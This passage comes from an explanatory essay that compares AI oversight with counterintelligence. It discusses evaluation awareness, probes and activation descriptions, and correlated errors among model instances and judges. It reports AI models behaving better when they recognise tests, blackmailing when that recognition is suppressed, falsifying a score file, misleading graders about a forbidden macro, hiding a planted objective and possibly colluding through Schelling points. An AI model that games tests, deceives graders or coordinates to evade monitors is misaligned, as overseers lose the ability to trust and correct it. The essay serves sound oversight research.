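In this case, a test of 1,000 queries, each run once, would almost certainly show no failures. But 100,000 queries would probably include one on which the model fails about once in 60 tries.

Jones and colleagues tried the method on two Claude models and their untuned base versions, using requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. From tests of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast how risky the riskiest query would be among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true figure 72 per cent of the time. It was too low 34 per cent of the time, while a simpler statistical method was too low 72 per cent of the time. The forecasts are accurate enough to warn a developer that a clean test is misleading,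 but not to certify that a model is safe.

This method gives overseers of AI models an advantage over handlers, who cannot measure how close a seemingly loyal agent came to betrayal. But like the 3/*n* rule, it assumes that test queries come from the same population as queries in actual use. If the model can tell the two apart and behaves differently as a result, neither calculation bounds what it will do outside the tests.

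### Can models recognise a test?

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, or its belief that it is. Needham and colleagues first measured it systematically in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). They asked nine leading models to tell test transcripts from real-use transcripts, using 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. They scored the models by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real-use transcript. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The best model scored 0.83 overall, against 0.92 for a simple human baseline. Scores reached 0.95 on transcripts of multi-step tasks with tool use.

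Newer models do better. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise at LASR Labs with the UK AI Security Institute, using 12 models and 746 newer transcripts. They had 20 questions, such as whether somebody would use the answer or only score it, and for each model they chose up to five that best brought out its ability. AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest overall, and the newest model scored highest within each of three companies' model families.

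Such studies partly measure style. Li and colleagues found that every model they tested rated transcripts written by Claude models as more like real use, and that which model wrote a transcript explained about 11 per cent of the variation in scores. Their real transcripts also came from public collections, which may not resemble any company's traffic. Li and colleagues regard their scores as an upper limit on what models detect unprompted, since a model that cannot spot a test when asked is unlikely to do so otherwise. This assumes that the model answers honestly, which nobody has tested.

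A scheming model that detected tests with an AUROC of 0.89 could not rely on recognising them to pass every one. It might flag 80 per cent of tests and 20 per cent of real tasks. If it misbehaved whenever it saw no sign of a test, it would misbehave in a fifth of the tests, and overseers would soon find out. To avoid that, it would have to behave well in much of its real work too, as in the game that Chen and colleagues analysed. But 0.89 is an average, and recognition varies widely between tests. Three of the leading models usually recognised several well-known benchmarks, and a clean record on those is much weaker evidence than one on tests that models mistake for real work. The deterrence calculation also depends on the strength of the most revealing clue, which an average score does not show.

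Overseers can also count how often a model mentions a test in its written reasoning, and the rates vary widely. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate rose from 20 to 80 per cent during training. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) found rates below 5 per cent in every condition for 11 of 15 models. The two measurements used different scenarios and counting methods. A low count also cannot rule out silent recognition, since researchers have found awareness in models' activations that the models did not state.

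Developers themselves now report that models can recognize when they are being tested. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, the document describing the model and its test results, Anthropic calls the rates of evaluation awareness "significant, and not always verbalized". Anthropic also reports that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions tests significantly more often than earlier models did. An outside critique, *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, argues that the company still underestimates the problem. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) reports that an outside evaluator refused to give a verdict on one model's alignment because the model mentioned tests so often that the evaluator considered its own results unreliable.

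### Does recognising a test change what the model does?

A model may notice a test and still do what it would have done anyway, just as a person who spots a fake phishing email may delete it as he would a real one. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) therefore separates recognising a test, saying so and changing behaviour because of it. The test is misleading only if the model's behaviour changes.

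To find out whether a model's belief that it is being tested affects its behaviour, overseers have to change that belief and see whether the behaviour changes. Comparing the runs in which the model mentions a test with those in which it doesn't isn't enough, because runs with longer or more careful reasoning might contain both more remarks about testing and fewer bad acts, without one causing the other.

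*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Apollo Research and OpenAI, 2025) studied OpenAI models trained to reason about rules against scheming before acting. Across 26 kinds of test, o3's rate of covert acts, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly, fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they were being tested. Covert acts became rarer when the researchers increased this awareness and more frequent when they reduced it. The researchers could not rule out that some of the improvement came from models recognising the tests.

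*Value Leakage* (2026) describes a simpler counterfactual rerun. Its experiment measured how far a note about a donation biased models' answers. The researchers repeated it with a sentence before each prompt telling the model that the prompt was part of an evaluation designed to test its behaviour. Almost all the models then showed less bias, and they mentioned testing more often. The researchers found this reassuring about their original results. They reasoned that the models hadn't already believed they were in a test, since the added sentence would then have made no difference. The result is less reassuring for anyone who relies on test records, because it shows that many models behave better when told they are being tested. The effect of mere suspicion may be smaller, since being told is a stronger cue.

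Other experiments intervene inside the model. Some researchers have altered a model's internal signal that it is being tested, which changed how willing it was to comply with harmful requests. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) summarises another experiment, in which Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its activations so that it behaved during the test as it did with real users.

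However, the same survey of earlier work cites a 2026 study by Knecht and colleagues, which found that reasoning models' statements that they are being tested have little effect on their behaviour. Nayan and colleagues found in the same year that recognising tests, acting on that recognition and controlling it vary independently across models. These findings don't contradict the Apollo result, because they concern different models and situations, but they mean that a high recognition score is not enough to dismiss a clean record. The effect of recognition has to be measured for each model, in the kind of situation that matters. Rerunning the model with and without a test cue measures it directly, but requires another few thousand runs.

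### Tests made from real work

Overseers can make a test harder to recognise by building it from real work. Researchers at OpenAI proposed taking a real conversation, removing the assistant's last reply and having the new model write a replacement. The user's request is then genuine, with the typing errors and odd details that test writers forget to invent.

However, the earlier replies in the conversation still come from another model. Li and colleagues replaced up to nine of the last messages and found that the original model's style still affected how much the conversation looked like a test. They recommend using conversations from the same model family. Work with tools is harder to reproduce because the websites and files that the first model used may have changed. Few ordinary conversations contain an opportunity to do serious harm, so overseers who want to test for that have to add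 one, which again risks introducing an artificial detail.

Overseers can also compare the model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in actual use. Suppose they find no bad acts in 3,000 tests, but 12 in 10,000 real tasks that they examine closely. If the true rate were the same in both, the chance that all 12 would fall among the real tasks would be (10,000/13,000)¹², or about 4 per cent. This is reason to suspect that the model behaves better in tests, though the real tasks may have been harder. To find out, overseers can rerun the 12 tasks from just before each bad act, once unchanged and once with a sign that the task is a test. If the bad acts disappear only when the sign is there, task difficulty does not explain the difference.

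This comparison depends on overseers noticing bad acts in real use. If a model hides its misconduct well, the real tasks will look as clean as the tests, and the agreement between the two records will be misleading. Intelligence services have the same problem with a successful double agent, whose file may contain nothing but good reports. Overseers of a model can at least examine a random sample of real tasks much more thoroughly than they could examine all of them. If they find no bad acts in 3,000 such tasks, the 0.1 per cent limit applies to the model's actual work, provided that their examination would have caught any bad act and the work stays much the same.

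## Does seeing inside a model solve the problem of the closed mind?

A model that hides its misconduct well will appear to behave well in staged tests, reruns and samples of real work. Intelligence services have tried to get around the same problem with the polygraph, which records heart rate and other bodily processes while an examiner asks questions. The examiner infers from changes in the readings whether the person is lying.

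Polygraph readings are only loosely connected to lying. A liar may fear that the examiner will see through him, but an honest person can feel the same fear. *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a scientific review by the National Research Council, cites evidence that honest people whom others already believe guilty may react as liars do. If Nosenko was honest, he was in that position when he took his later tests.

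To show what this means for screening, the review imagines 10,000 government employees, 10 of them spies. It assumes a polygraph with an accuracy index of 0.90; the index is the same measure as the AUROC scores for recognising tests. If examiners set the threshold to catch 8 of the 10 spies, they also fail 1,598 loyal people, so about one in 200 of those who fail is a spy. If they set it to fail 39 loyal people, they catch 2 spies and clear the other 8.

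Even these figures overstate the polygraph's accuracy in screening. The median accuracy index in laboratory studies was 0.86, but the National Research Council expected real screening to be less accurate than tests about a specific incident, because screening questions are more ambiguous and the truth is harder to establish. Congress told the Department of Energy to revamp its polygraph programme in response to the review. Six years later, the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (2009) still listed abolishing polygraph screening as an option.

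Aldrich Ames passed his polygraphs while living far beyond his visible means, as Graves recounts. Investigators caught him through his finances, reports from other sources and an inquiry across several agencies. Intelligence services still judge loyalty mainly by conduct. A model's overseers have more evidence, because they can record all its activations without its cooperation, but they have no reliable way to interpret them.

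### What overseers can read

The reasoning that many models write out before they answer is the easiest thing to read. The model produces it in the same way as any other text, even though it looks like a view into the model's mind. The UK's AI Security Institute therefore counts it as external behaviour, along with the final answer.

Written reasoning affects what a model does next. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) reports two results from the anti-scheming tests of OpenAI's o3. Deleting remarks about being tested from the model's reasoning raised the rate of covert acts from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent, and inserting such remarks lowered it from 24.5 to 18.6 per cent. The reasoning is therefore some evidence of why a model acted, as a spy's diary would be. But a spy who expects a search may leave things out of his diary, and Graves warns that a model can come to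 perform in its visible reasoning too.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, note that the most sophisticated deception they know of in current models depends on written reasoning, because models struggle to carry out complicated plans without it. They admit that this may partly reflect what researchers can measure, since deception without written reasoning is harder to notice. They also doubt that the dependence will last, because future models may do more computation before each word, write their reasoning in a hidden code, or stop reasoning in ordinary language.

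A *probe* is a classifier that researchers train on a model's activations. They label examples as honest or deceptive, record the activations for each, and fit a formula, often a simple weighted sum, that gives the two groups different scores. Probes take little extra computation, because the model calculates the activations anyway. Interrogation works on people, to the extent that it does, because liars tend to be under stress. A probe similarly needs something consistent to happen inside the model whenever it deceives. Smith and colleagues consider it an open question whether anything does. They expect the simpler, reflex-like kinds of deception to have separate mechanisms.

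Newer methods turn activations into text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two extra copies of the model they want to study. The first copy receives the activations from one point in a text and writes a short description of them. The second receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activations. Training rewards the pair for rebuilding them accurately. The researchers at Anthropic score the result by

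1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance of the activations from their mean),

which is 0 if the second copy merely guesses the average and 1 if it rebuilds everything perfectly. Their finished systems scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

This reward does not require the descriptions to be true, or even readable. The researchers keep them readable by first training the describing copy on ordinary summaries. The copy still invents details, such as quotations that do not appear in the text. Anyone can check these against the text, but it is much harder to check claims about what the model was thinking. The researchers therefore give more weight to themes that recur at neighbouring points, because these are more often true, and look for confirmation by other methods.

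One way to confirm a description of a model's activations is to change the activations and see what happens. In one case, the descriptions suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 was planning to end a couplet with "rabbit". The researchers rewrote the description to be about a mouse, converted both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's own activations. The model switched to the intended rhyme about half the time.

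Another paper from Anthropic, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), introduces the *Jacobian lens*. For each item in the model's vocabulary, the method estimates how much a small change in the activations alters the model's chance of producing that item, now or later, averaged over 1,000 sample texts. Researchers can use it to turn the activations at any point into a ranked list of words the model is disposed to say, even if it never says them. The lens can identify only ideas that correspond to a single vocabulary item, and its results are mostly unreadable for about the first third of the model's processing.

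The patterns that the lens picks out make up less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that when researchers removed these patterns, the model still wrote fluently but could hardly reason in several steps. The lens might therefore find traces of a scheme that the model had to work out silently, but it might miss a trained habit of deceiving, which needs no such reasoning.

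### What the readings have turned up

These methods have found signs that models recognise tests without saying so. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test of whether Claude would do something destructive while writing code. The descriptions suggested that Claude suspected a test 16 per cent of the time, although it never wrote this. The figure was 26 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and below 1 per cent in real conversations.

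The percentages are useful for comparing tests, but they do not measure how strongly the model believes it is being tested. The researchers sampled 50 points in each transcript and counted the transcript if any description mentioned a test, so sampling a different number of points would have given a different percentage. As a check, they rewrote the prompts of eleven tests to be more realistic, and the measured suspicion fell or stayed the same in all eleven. But in the blackmail scenario, the descriptions showed suspicion less often than the model stated it outright, so the method misses some cases.

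Claude Sonnet 4.5 hardly ever resorts to blackmail in that scenario. The Jacobian lens showed the words "fake" and "fictional" before the model had written anything. Anthropic reports that when researchers switched off the patterns for these and similar words, the model sometimes threatened blackmail. Its good conduct therefore seems to have depended at least partly, and perhaps entirely, on recognising the test. This assumes that switching off the patterns did not cause the misbehaviour in some other way.

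The readings can also help explain known misconduct. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic asked it to improve a system's performance score, and it edited the score file instead. The lens showed "manipulation" as the model typed the false values. Claude Mythos Preview used a macro, a kind of shortcut in code, after being told not to, and then wrote a line in its program saying it had used none. The descriptions Fraser-Taliente and colleagues obtained suggest the model meant the line to mislead whoever graded the work.

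A word such as "deception" in a reading does not always mean that the model planned to deceive. The same researchers gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculator tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the tool's different result. The descriptions mentioned deception only at the point where the model gave its answer. The researchers concluded that it had noticed the mismatch, not that it had planned a lie. A separate method indicated that the model had worked out 491 before it used the tool and had relied on its own result.

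A hidden purpose is harder to find when no particular misdeed has revealed it. To test this, Marks and colleagues trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 in 2025 to have a planted objective. Its training included invented documents about an Oxford study that had supposedly listed 52 biases of *reward models*, the systems that score a model's answers during training. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases, for example by putting chocolate in recipes, and to hide that it was doing so. An auditor succeeds by discovering the single purpose behind these odd habits.

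Fraser-Taliente and colleagues set this task for an AI auditor that could question and inspect the model. With the activation descriptions but no training data, the auditor won 12 to 15 per cent of the time. Without the descriptions, it won less than 3 per cent of the time, even when it had other tools for reading activations. The descriptions clearly helped, but the auditor still failed in at least 85 per cent of attempts, although the researchers had told it that the model was misaligned. The result also depended on which stage of the model's processing the descriptions covered. Those from a later stage mentioned individual biases but not the purpose that connected them.

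The auditor did better when it could search the documents from the first stage of training. It often found the fictitious study almost at once, and the descriptions did not help. The FBI caught Robert Hanssen in a similar way. Graves writes that evidence from a Russian source exposed him after routine monitoring had failed to. A developer already holds its model's training data, whereas an intelligence service must steal or buy the other side's files. However, a model could acquire a bad objective without any document describing it.

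One result from the lens comes close to detecting disloyalty in the absence of misconduct. Researchers had trained a model to write subtly sabotaged code. When the model began responding to ordinary coding requests, the lens showed "secretly", "deliberately" and "fraud", even when the code looked unremarkable. The lens showed no such words for an unmodified model.

### Finding 100 bad transcripts in a million

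Suppose a probe catches 95 per cent of the transcripts in which a model deceives someone and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others. Overseers run it on a million transcripts, of which 100 are deceptive. It catches 95 of those but also flags about 10,000 of the others, so fewer than one flag in 100 is correct.

This probe is much more accurate than a polygraph. It is 95 times as likely to flag a deceptive transcript as an honest one, whereas examiners using the more sensitive polygraph setting are only 5 times as likely to fail a spy as a loyal employee. But only one transcript in 10,000 is deceptive, while one employee in 1,000 was a spy, so a flag from the probe is only about twice as likely to be correct as a failed polygraph.

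Even the total number of flags is weak evidence of whether any transcripts are deceptive. If all one million transcripts were honest, the probe would flag about 10,000 of them, give or take about 100 by chance. The 100 deceptive transcripts raise the expected total by only 94.

Doctors who screen for a disease can give everyone who tests positive a more accurate but more expensive test. The National Research Council points out that no such follow-up exists for the polygraph. A second polygraph adds little information, because an honest person who was anxious during the first is likely to be anxious again.

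Running the same probe again on the same activations would give no new information, but overseers can obtain descriptions of the activations around the flagged passage or rerun the model from just before it. If the model made a false statement that helped it reach some goal, they can remove the goal and see whether the statement disappears. A model that is mistaken should repeat the error even without the goal.

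| Screening method | Guilty caught | Innocent flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polygraph, set to catch most spies | 8 of 10 | 1,598 of 9,990 | 0.5% |
| Polygraph, set to limit false alarms | 2 of 10 | 39 of 9,990 | 5% |
| Probe alone | 95 of 100 | about 10,000 of 999,900 | 0.9% |
| Probe, then an equally accurate test with unrelated errors | about 90 of 100 | about 100 of 999,900 | 47% |

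The last row depends on the two tests making different mistakes. Suppose that half of the probe's false alarms had a cause that also produced false alarms in the second test, such as stories about fraud the model wrote at a user's request. About 5,050 honest transcripts would then remain flagged, and only one flag in 57 would be correct. Reruns are a useful second test because they measure what the model does, so they don't necessarily share the faults of a method that reads activations.

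The follow-up work is feasible if overseers confine it to flagged transcripts. Rerunning each of them 20 times would take about 200,000 runs, a fifth as many as the original million. Descriptions take a lot of computation because the describing copy writes about 500 fragments of text for each point it examines. At 50 points per transcript, describing the flagged transcripts would take about 250 million fragments, compared with 25 billion for all million transcripts.

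Overseers can also tolerate more false alarms than employers can. If examiners wrongly fail 1,598 loyal people, they cast suspicion on them all and may drive good staff away. Wrongly flagging an honest transcript mostly wastes a reviewer's time.

### No confirmed deceiver to test on

The 95 per cent in that example was an assumption. To measure how often a probe is right, researchers need transcripts they know to be deceptive and others they know to be honest. Smith and colleagues argue that nobody has such a collection for *strategic* deception, in which a model tries to make someone believe something false in order to achieve an outcome.

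A false statement can have several causes. An opossum plays dead by instinct, whereas a poker player bluffs because of what he expects his opponent to conclude. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may be reacting more like the opossum. A model may also be playing a part. One honesty benchmark casts the model as a guard who must tell the President whether a secret facility has been breached. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a false assurance, but it also described its character's posture and racing adrenaline, as a novelist would, so it may not have been trying to deceive anyone.

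A prompt can even change what a model seems to believe. When the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, it kept to that identity so persistently that they thought it probably believed them. A handler usually has some idea of what a spy wants and can use that to interpret his actions. Overseers may be unsure of both a model's goals and its beliefs, and the same conduct then fits many explanations.

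Intelligence services have confirmed some traitors, such as Ames and Hanssen, but polygraph research has mostly relied on mock crimes. A planted objective is the AI equivalent of a mock crime. Researchers know the right answer because they arranged the deception, which may make it unlike deception that arises on its own. The model with the planted objective had learned from documents that described its purpose in words. A goal that developed without such a description might be harder to detect with a method that produces words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss information that a model cannot put into words.

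Researchers could instead label transcripts as deceptive whenever the written reasoning states an intention to deceive. But they would then label every silent deception as honest, and a probe trained or tested on those labels might only recognise talk about deceit. Smith and colleagues argue that nobody can yet show that today's detectors work on strategic deception, though they do not claim that the detectors will fail. They argue that overseers need evidence that a detector works before they do something as disruptive as pausing a deployment because of its result.

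The cases from Anthropic's audits are more natural, since nobody trained Opus 4.6 to falsify a score. However, the edited file had already exposed the misconduct, and the evidence that the model intended it came mainly from reading its activations. Experiments that change the activations and observe how the model's behavior changes are more convincing. In one, switching off the activations for "fake" and "fictional" brought back blackmail. Researchers still check what the readings mean against the model's behavior in these experiments.

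Some people can learn to control the bodily reactions that a polygraph measures, at least in laboratory conditions. Claude appears to have limited control over its activations. Anthropic reports that when researchers told it not to think about something, the lens still showed the idea much more strongly than if they had never mentioned it. But training can change what the lens shows. In another experiment, researchers trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted its work. Words such as "honest" then appeared in its readings even when nobody interrupted, and its conduct improved. Removing those patterns largely undid the improvement, so the words were connected to real behaviour in this case. If the developer had rewarded the model for the readings, it might have learned to produce reassuring ones without behaving any better.

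### Who is allowed to look

The developer decides who can use most of these methods. Outsiders with *black-box* access can only send questions to a model and read its answers, while *white-box* access also lets them examine its internal workings. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) observed that recent outside audits of leading AI systems had relied mainly on black-box access, and argued that an audit's effectiveness depends on how much access the auditors have.

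The results from 2026 show what such auditors can miss. In seven of 16 tests of Claude Opus 4.6, an evaluator who saw only the text would have found no suspicion of a test, but the descriptions of the model's activations showed suspicion in more than 5 per cent of transcripts. In an earlier analysis of Mythos Preview, Anthropic found unstated awareness of testing in 6.5 per cent of cases and stated awareness in 0.8 per cent.

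Apollo Research therefore wants outside evaluators to receive the model's full written reasoning and activations, versions of the model with weaker safety training, and permission to train it further. If a developer can turn down its model's awareness of being tested, outside evaluators should be able to as well. In general, they should get whatever access the developer's own evaluators used, unless the developer can show that they do not need it. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI already says that in-house evaluators should have written reasoning and activations where appropriate.

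Apollo Research's business is evaluating models, so it would benefit from these rules, but the gap between stated and unstated awareness supports its argument. Developers have reason to worry about their trade secrets, and each additional organisation that holds a copy of the weights is another place spies could steal them from. Apollo suggests that evaluators could work in isolated environments, although researchers still have to settle the technical details.

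Graves notes that developers have the technical view of a model that intelligence agencies need, while agencies have the classified material and know what is at stake. This split is a further difficulty for an agency that buys a model, because activations depend on the context as well as the weights. A developer that inspects the model on its own premises does not see the activations produced when the model reads a classified report. The agency has the report but may lack the weights or the tools to inspect the model.

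Graves wants her proposed counterintelligence officers to check whether a model's visible answers match what inspection tools suggest was happening inside it. She thinks an agency that could inspect a model but chose not to would struggle to defend that choice later. To run those checks on its own classified work, an agency would have to secure the tools and access when it buys the model. If the contract provides only the model's answers, the agency will have to judge the model by its conduct, as a handler judges a spy.

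## What changes when the agents are copies of one another?

Many organisations require a second person to approve anything that one employee could badly misuse, such as a large payment or a change to critical software. The second person may catch honest mistakes, and also makes betrayal harder, because a disloyal employee needs a disloyal colleague to approve his work.

Suppose, pessimistically, that each human reviewer in an organisation has a 10 per cent chance of being disloyal, and that five reviewers must approve every change. If their loyalties are independent, all five are disloyal with probability 0.1⁵, or once in 100,000 cases. Now suppose that five instances of one model replace them, that the model has a 10 per cent chance of being disposed to betray its overseers, and that every instance shares its disposition. Each reviewer is as risky as before, but all five are now disloyal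 once in ten cases, which is 10,000 times as often. Adding a sixth reviewer would make the human panel ten times safer but would not make the panel of instances any safer.

Most groups fall between these extremes. Suppose the five reviewers share one disposition with probability *r* and otherwise have independent ones. The correlation between any two of them is then *r*. Even if *r* is only 0.01, all five are disloyal about once in 990 cases, roughly 100 times as often as if they were always independent. A rare common cause can therefore account for almost every case in which all five are disloyal.

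Disloyalty is probably more correlated among instances of a model than among employees. Redwood Research considers it very plausible that a model scheming in one context is also scheming in another, or after further training on somewhat different data. It concludes that overseers can't expect to catch most harmful acts just by having instances of a model they don't trust check each other's work. The correlation need not be perfect, though, because an instance that reviews code has a different context from the one that wrote it, and the same weights can produce different behavior in different contexts.

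### Counting independent witnesses

Handlers also rely on independence when they compare reports from several human agents. If *n* witnesses are equally reliable, and the correlation between the errors of any two is *r*, their average is as reliable as that of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent witnesses. The same formula reduced 1,000 related test runs to about 93 independent ones in the discussion of reruns.

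| Correlation between witnesses | 10 witnesses are worth | 100 witnesses are worth | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the correlation between witnesses is *r*, a service never gets more evidence from them than it would from 1/*r* independent witnesses, however many it has. At a correlation of 0.5, that limit is two independent witnesses, so the hundredth witness adds almost nothing.

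Human agents can be just as dependent on one another. During the Second World War, MI5, the British security service, caught almost every spy Germany sent to Britain and had some of them report to Germany under its direction. A committee coordinated their reports, and its chairman, John Masterman, later wrote that MI5 had actively run and controlled the German espionage system in the country. MI5's most famous double agent, a Spaniard code-named Garbo, claimed to have 27 sub-agents, all of them invented. When several spies agreed, German officers appeared to have several witnesses, even though the same committee had coordinated all the reports.

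The CIA made a similar discovery in June 1987, when the Cuban intelligence officer Florentino Aspillaga defected and revealed that nearly all of the several dozen Cubans the agency believed it was running worked for Havana. Some had passed polygraphs. Cuban television soon broadcast film of their meetings and equipment. The CIA could have compared two agents' reports for years without learning whether either was loyal.

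These cases show that human agents can fail together too, but that making this happen takes a lot of work. MI5 and the Cubans had to recruit or turn people one at a time, brief them and keep their stories consistent, while instances of one model can agree without anyone arranging it.

More spies in Britain would not have helped Germany much, since MI5 would probably have caught them too. Germany needed evidence that MI5 did not control, such as aerial photographs. Overseers similarly gain less from a tenth instance of a model than from evidence that doesn't come from the model, such as a log kept by a separate system or a person's own inspection of the work.

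### Would a different model be an independent reviewer?

Overseers could ask another company's model to do the reviewing. That should help, but models from different companies make many of the same mistakes.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. In one public collection of results, covering 71 models, pairs agreed 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. In another, covering 349 models and mostly questions with ten choices, they agreed 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent by chance. Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more often. Pairs of more accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when the models came from different companies.

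A model that marks another's work will pass a wrong answer if it would have given the same answer itself. Kim and colleagues found that judge models overrated models less accurate than themselves for this reason. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that judge models favoured models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for accuracy. One Qwen model passed 71 per cent of a smaller Qwen model's answers but only 67 per cent of a Llama model's, although the Llama model scored higher when both took the questions as a multiple-choice test. The paper also found that models' mistakes were becoming more similar as the models became more capable. If that continues, reviewers will become less diverse just as the work becomes too difficult for people to check.

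People also fall for the same attractive wrong answers, so some of this agreement comes from the questions. But models do seem more alike than people, at least on creative tasks. Kim and colleagues cite a study by Wenger and Kenett in which models' responses to such tasks resembled one another much more than people's did.

Later studies have applied the formula for independent witnesses to panels of AI judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges with an average correlation of 0.39 were worth 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1 per cent), whereas independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on less than one. In *SynthAVE* (2026), 21 judges were worth about 2.6. The correlation was 0.53 within a model family (related models from one developer) and 0.34 between families. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a somewhat better result,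 with ten judges worth 3.51, but changing the model family, the style of the instructions or the random seed used in training did not eliminate the shared errors.

Asking a model the same question repeatedly and averaging its answers removes only part of the error. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) examined rough numerical estimates. Repeated estimates from one model varied almost independently around their average, but that average was wrong, often in the same direction as other models' averages. Thirty estimates from different models were equivalent to 1.65 independent ones.

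A panel can still outperform each of its members, as the 21 judges in *SynthAVE* did. But in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3 per cent of the time, while the best single model scored 90.5 per cent. For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the vote often missed it because models that were wrong tended to be wrong in the same way.

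To see what this means for a second reviewer, suppose each reviewer misses one sabotaged file in five. The chance that two reviewers both miss a file is

*p*² + *rp*(1 − *p*),

where *p* is 0.2. Two independent reviewers would both miss 4 per cent of the files. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) measured an average error correlation of 0.68 when it asked one model repeatedly and 0.47 between models from different families. At those values, the two reviewers would miss about 15 and 12 per cent. A second review is still worth having, and a different family makes it a little better, but neither arrangement comes close to independence.

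All these correlations describe mistakes on questions with known answers. Researchers have no comparable figure for disloyalty because they have no collection of models they know to be scheming. Two companies' models might make similar mistakes in law and mathematics but have unrelated goals, or they might have picked up the same undesirable goal from similar training.

### Can one model pass a trait to another?

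Models can also become more alike when one is trained on another's output. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called *subliminal learning*. They told a model, the teacher, to be obsessed with an animal, such as the cat, and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any output containing anything but numbers and trained a second model, the student, on the rest. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, it sometimes named the teacher's, although its training data never mentioned animals. The effect depended on the teacher and student having the same base model.

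A human agent doesn't change another agent's loyalty by passing him lists of numbers. If one model can influence another through such data, a company that trains a new model on an old one's output might pass on a trait that no one could find by reading the data. The two models would then be less independent than they looked.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that the effect is fragile. LoRA saves computation by leaving a model's original weights unchanged and training a small addition to them. In their experiments with open models, the strength of the effect depended on the size of this addition, and the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the surrounding text. In one case, the share of the student's answers that mentioned wolves rose from about 9 to 50 per cent when its instructions matched those used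 in training, but only to 13 per cent when it had none.

Subliminal learning is an unreliable way to spread a hidden goal, at least in the models Nief and colleagues tested. They could not check whether their explanation of the effect covers Cloud and colleagues' results with OpenAI's models, because OpenAI does not publish the details of its training service. Exact copies do not need subliminal learning to share a hidden goal, because they start with all the same traits.

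### The same error, the same goal and the same plan

Two instances can fail together without either being disloyal. A loyal reviewer with the same blind spot as the code's author will approve the bugs that blind spot hides. The evidence on correlated mistakes is about this kind of failure, which overseers can reduce with better tests or a reviewer that has different weaknesses.

Sharing weights does not guarantee sharing a goal. Two runners who both want to win a race are rivals. If each instance wants a high score on its own task, it may have no reason to help a copy that is working on something else. If the instances instead want the same state of the world, such as more power for AI systems, any copy's success serves all the others. Shulman's emulations would accept deletion because they had a common cause of this second kind.

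Instances that share a goal still have to coordinate. If they send messages, overseers can try to block or read them. Redwood Research points out that overseers can separate instances strictly, whereas spies in different departments can meet after work. But Redwood also worries that models might coordinate without communicating, by each choosing the option that the others are likely to choose. Economists call such an option a *Schelling point*. For example, two friends who lose each other in a city and can't phone may both go to the main railway station because each expects the other to think of it.

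Copies should be unusually good at coordinating without communication. Two strangers who each choose one of ten options at random will match 10 per cent of the time. Two instances that each choose the same favourite 90 per cent of the time will match about 81 per cent of the time, even if neither considers the other. However, this similarity only helps them do the same thing. If a plan needs one instance to act and another to ignore it, they need some difference in their contexts to determine which role each takes. Redwood Research presents coordination without communication as a possible danger but describes no actual case of it.

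A human spy and a scheming model would have more trouble working together than two spies or two models would. Redwood Research thinks regular stings would be much better at preventing collusion between a spy and a model than either of the other kinds. Spies can meet where their employer isn't watching, and models may share Schelling points, but neither advantage helps a spy and a model find each other.

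### Twelve hundred instances on one message board

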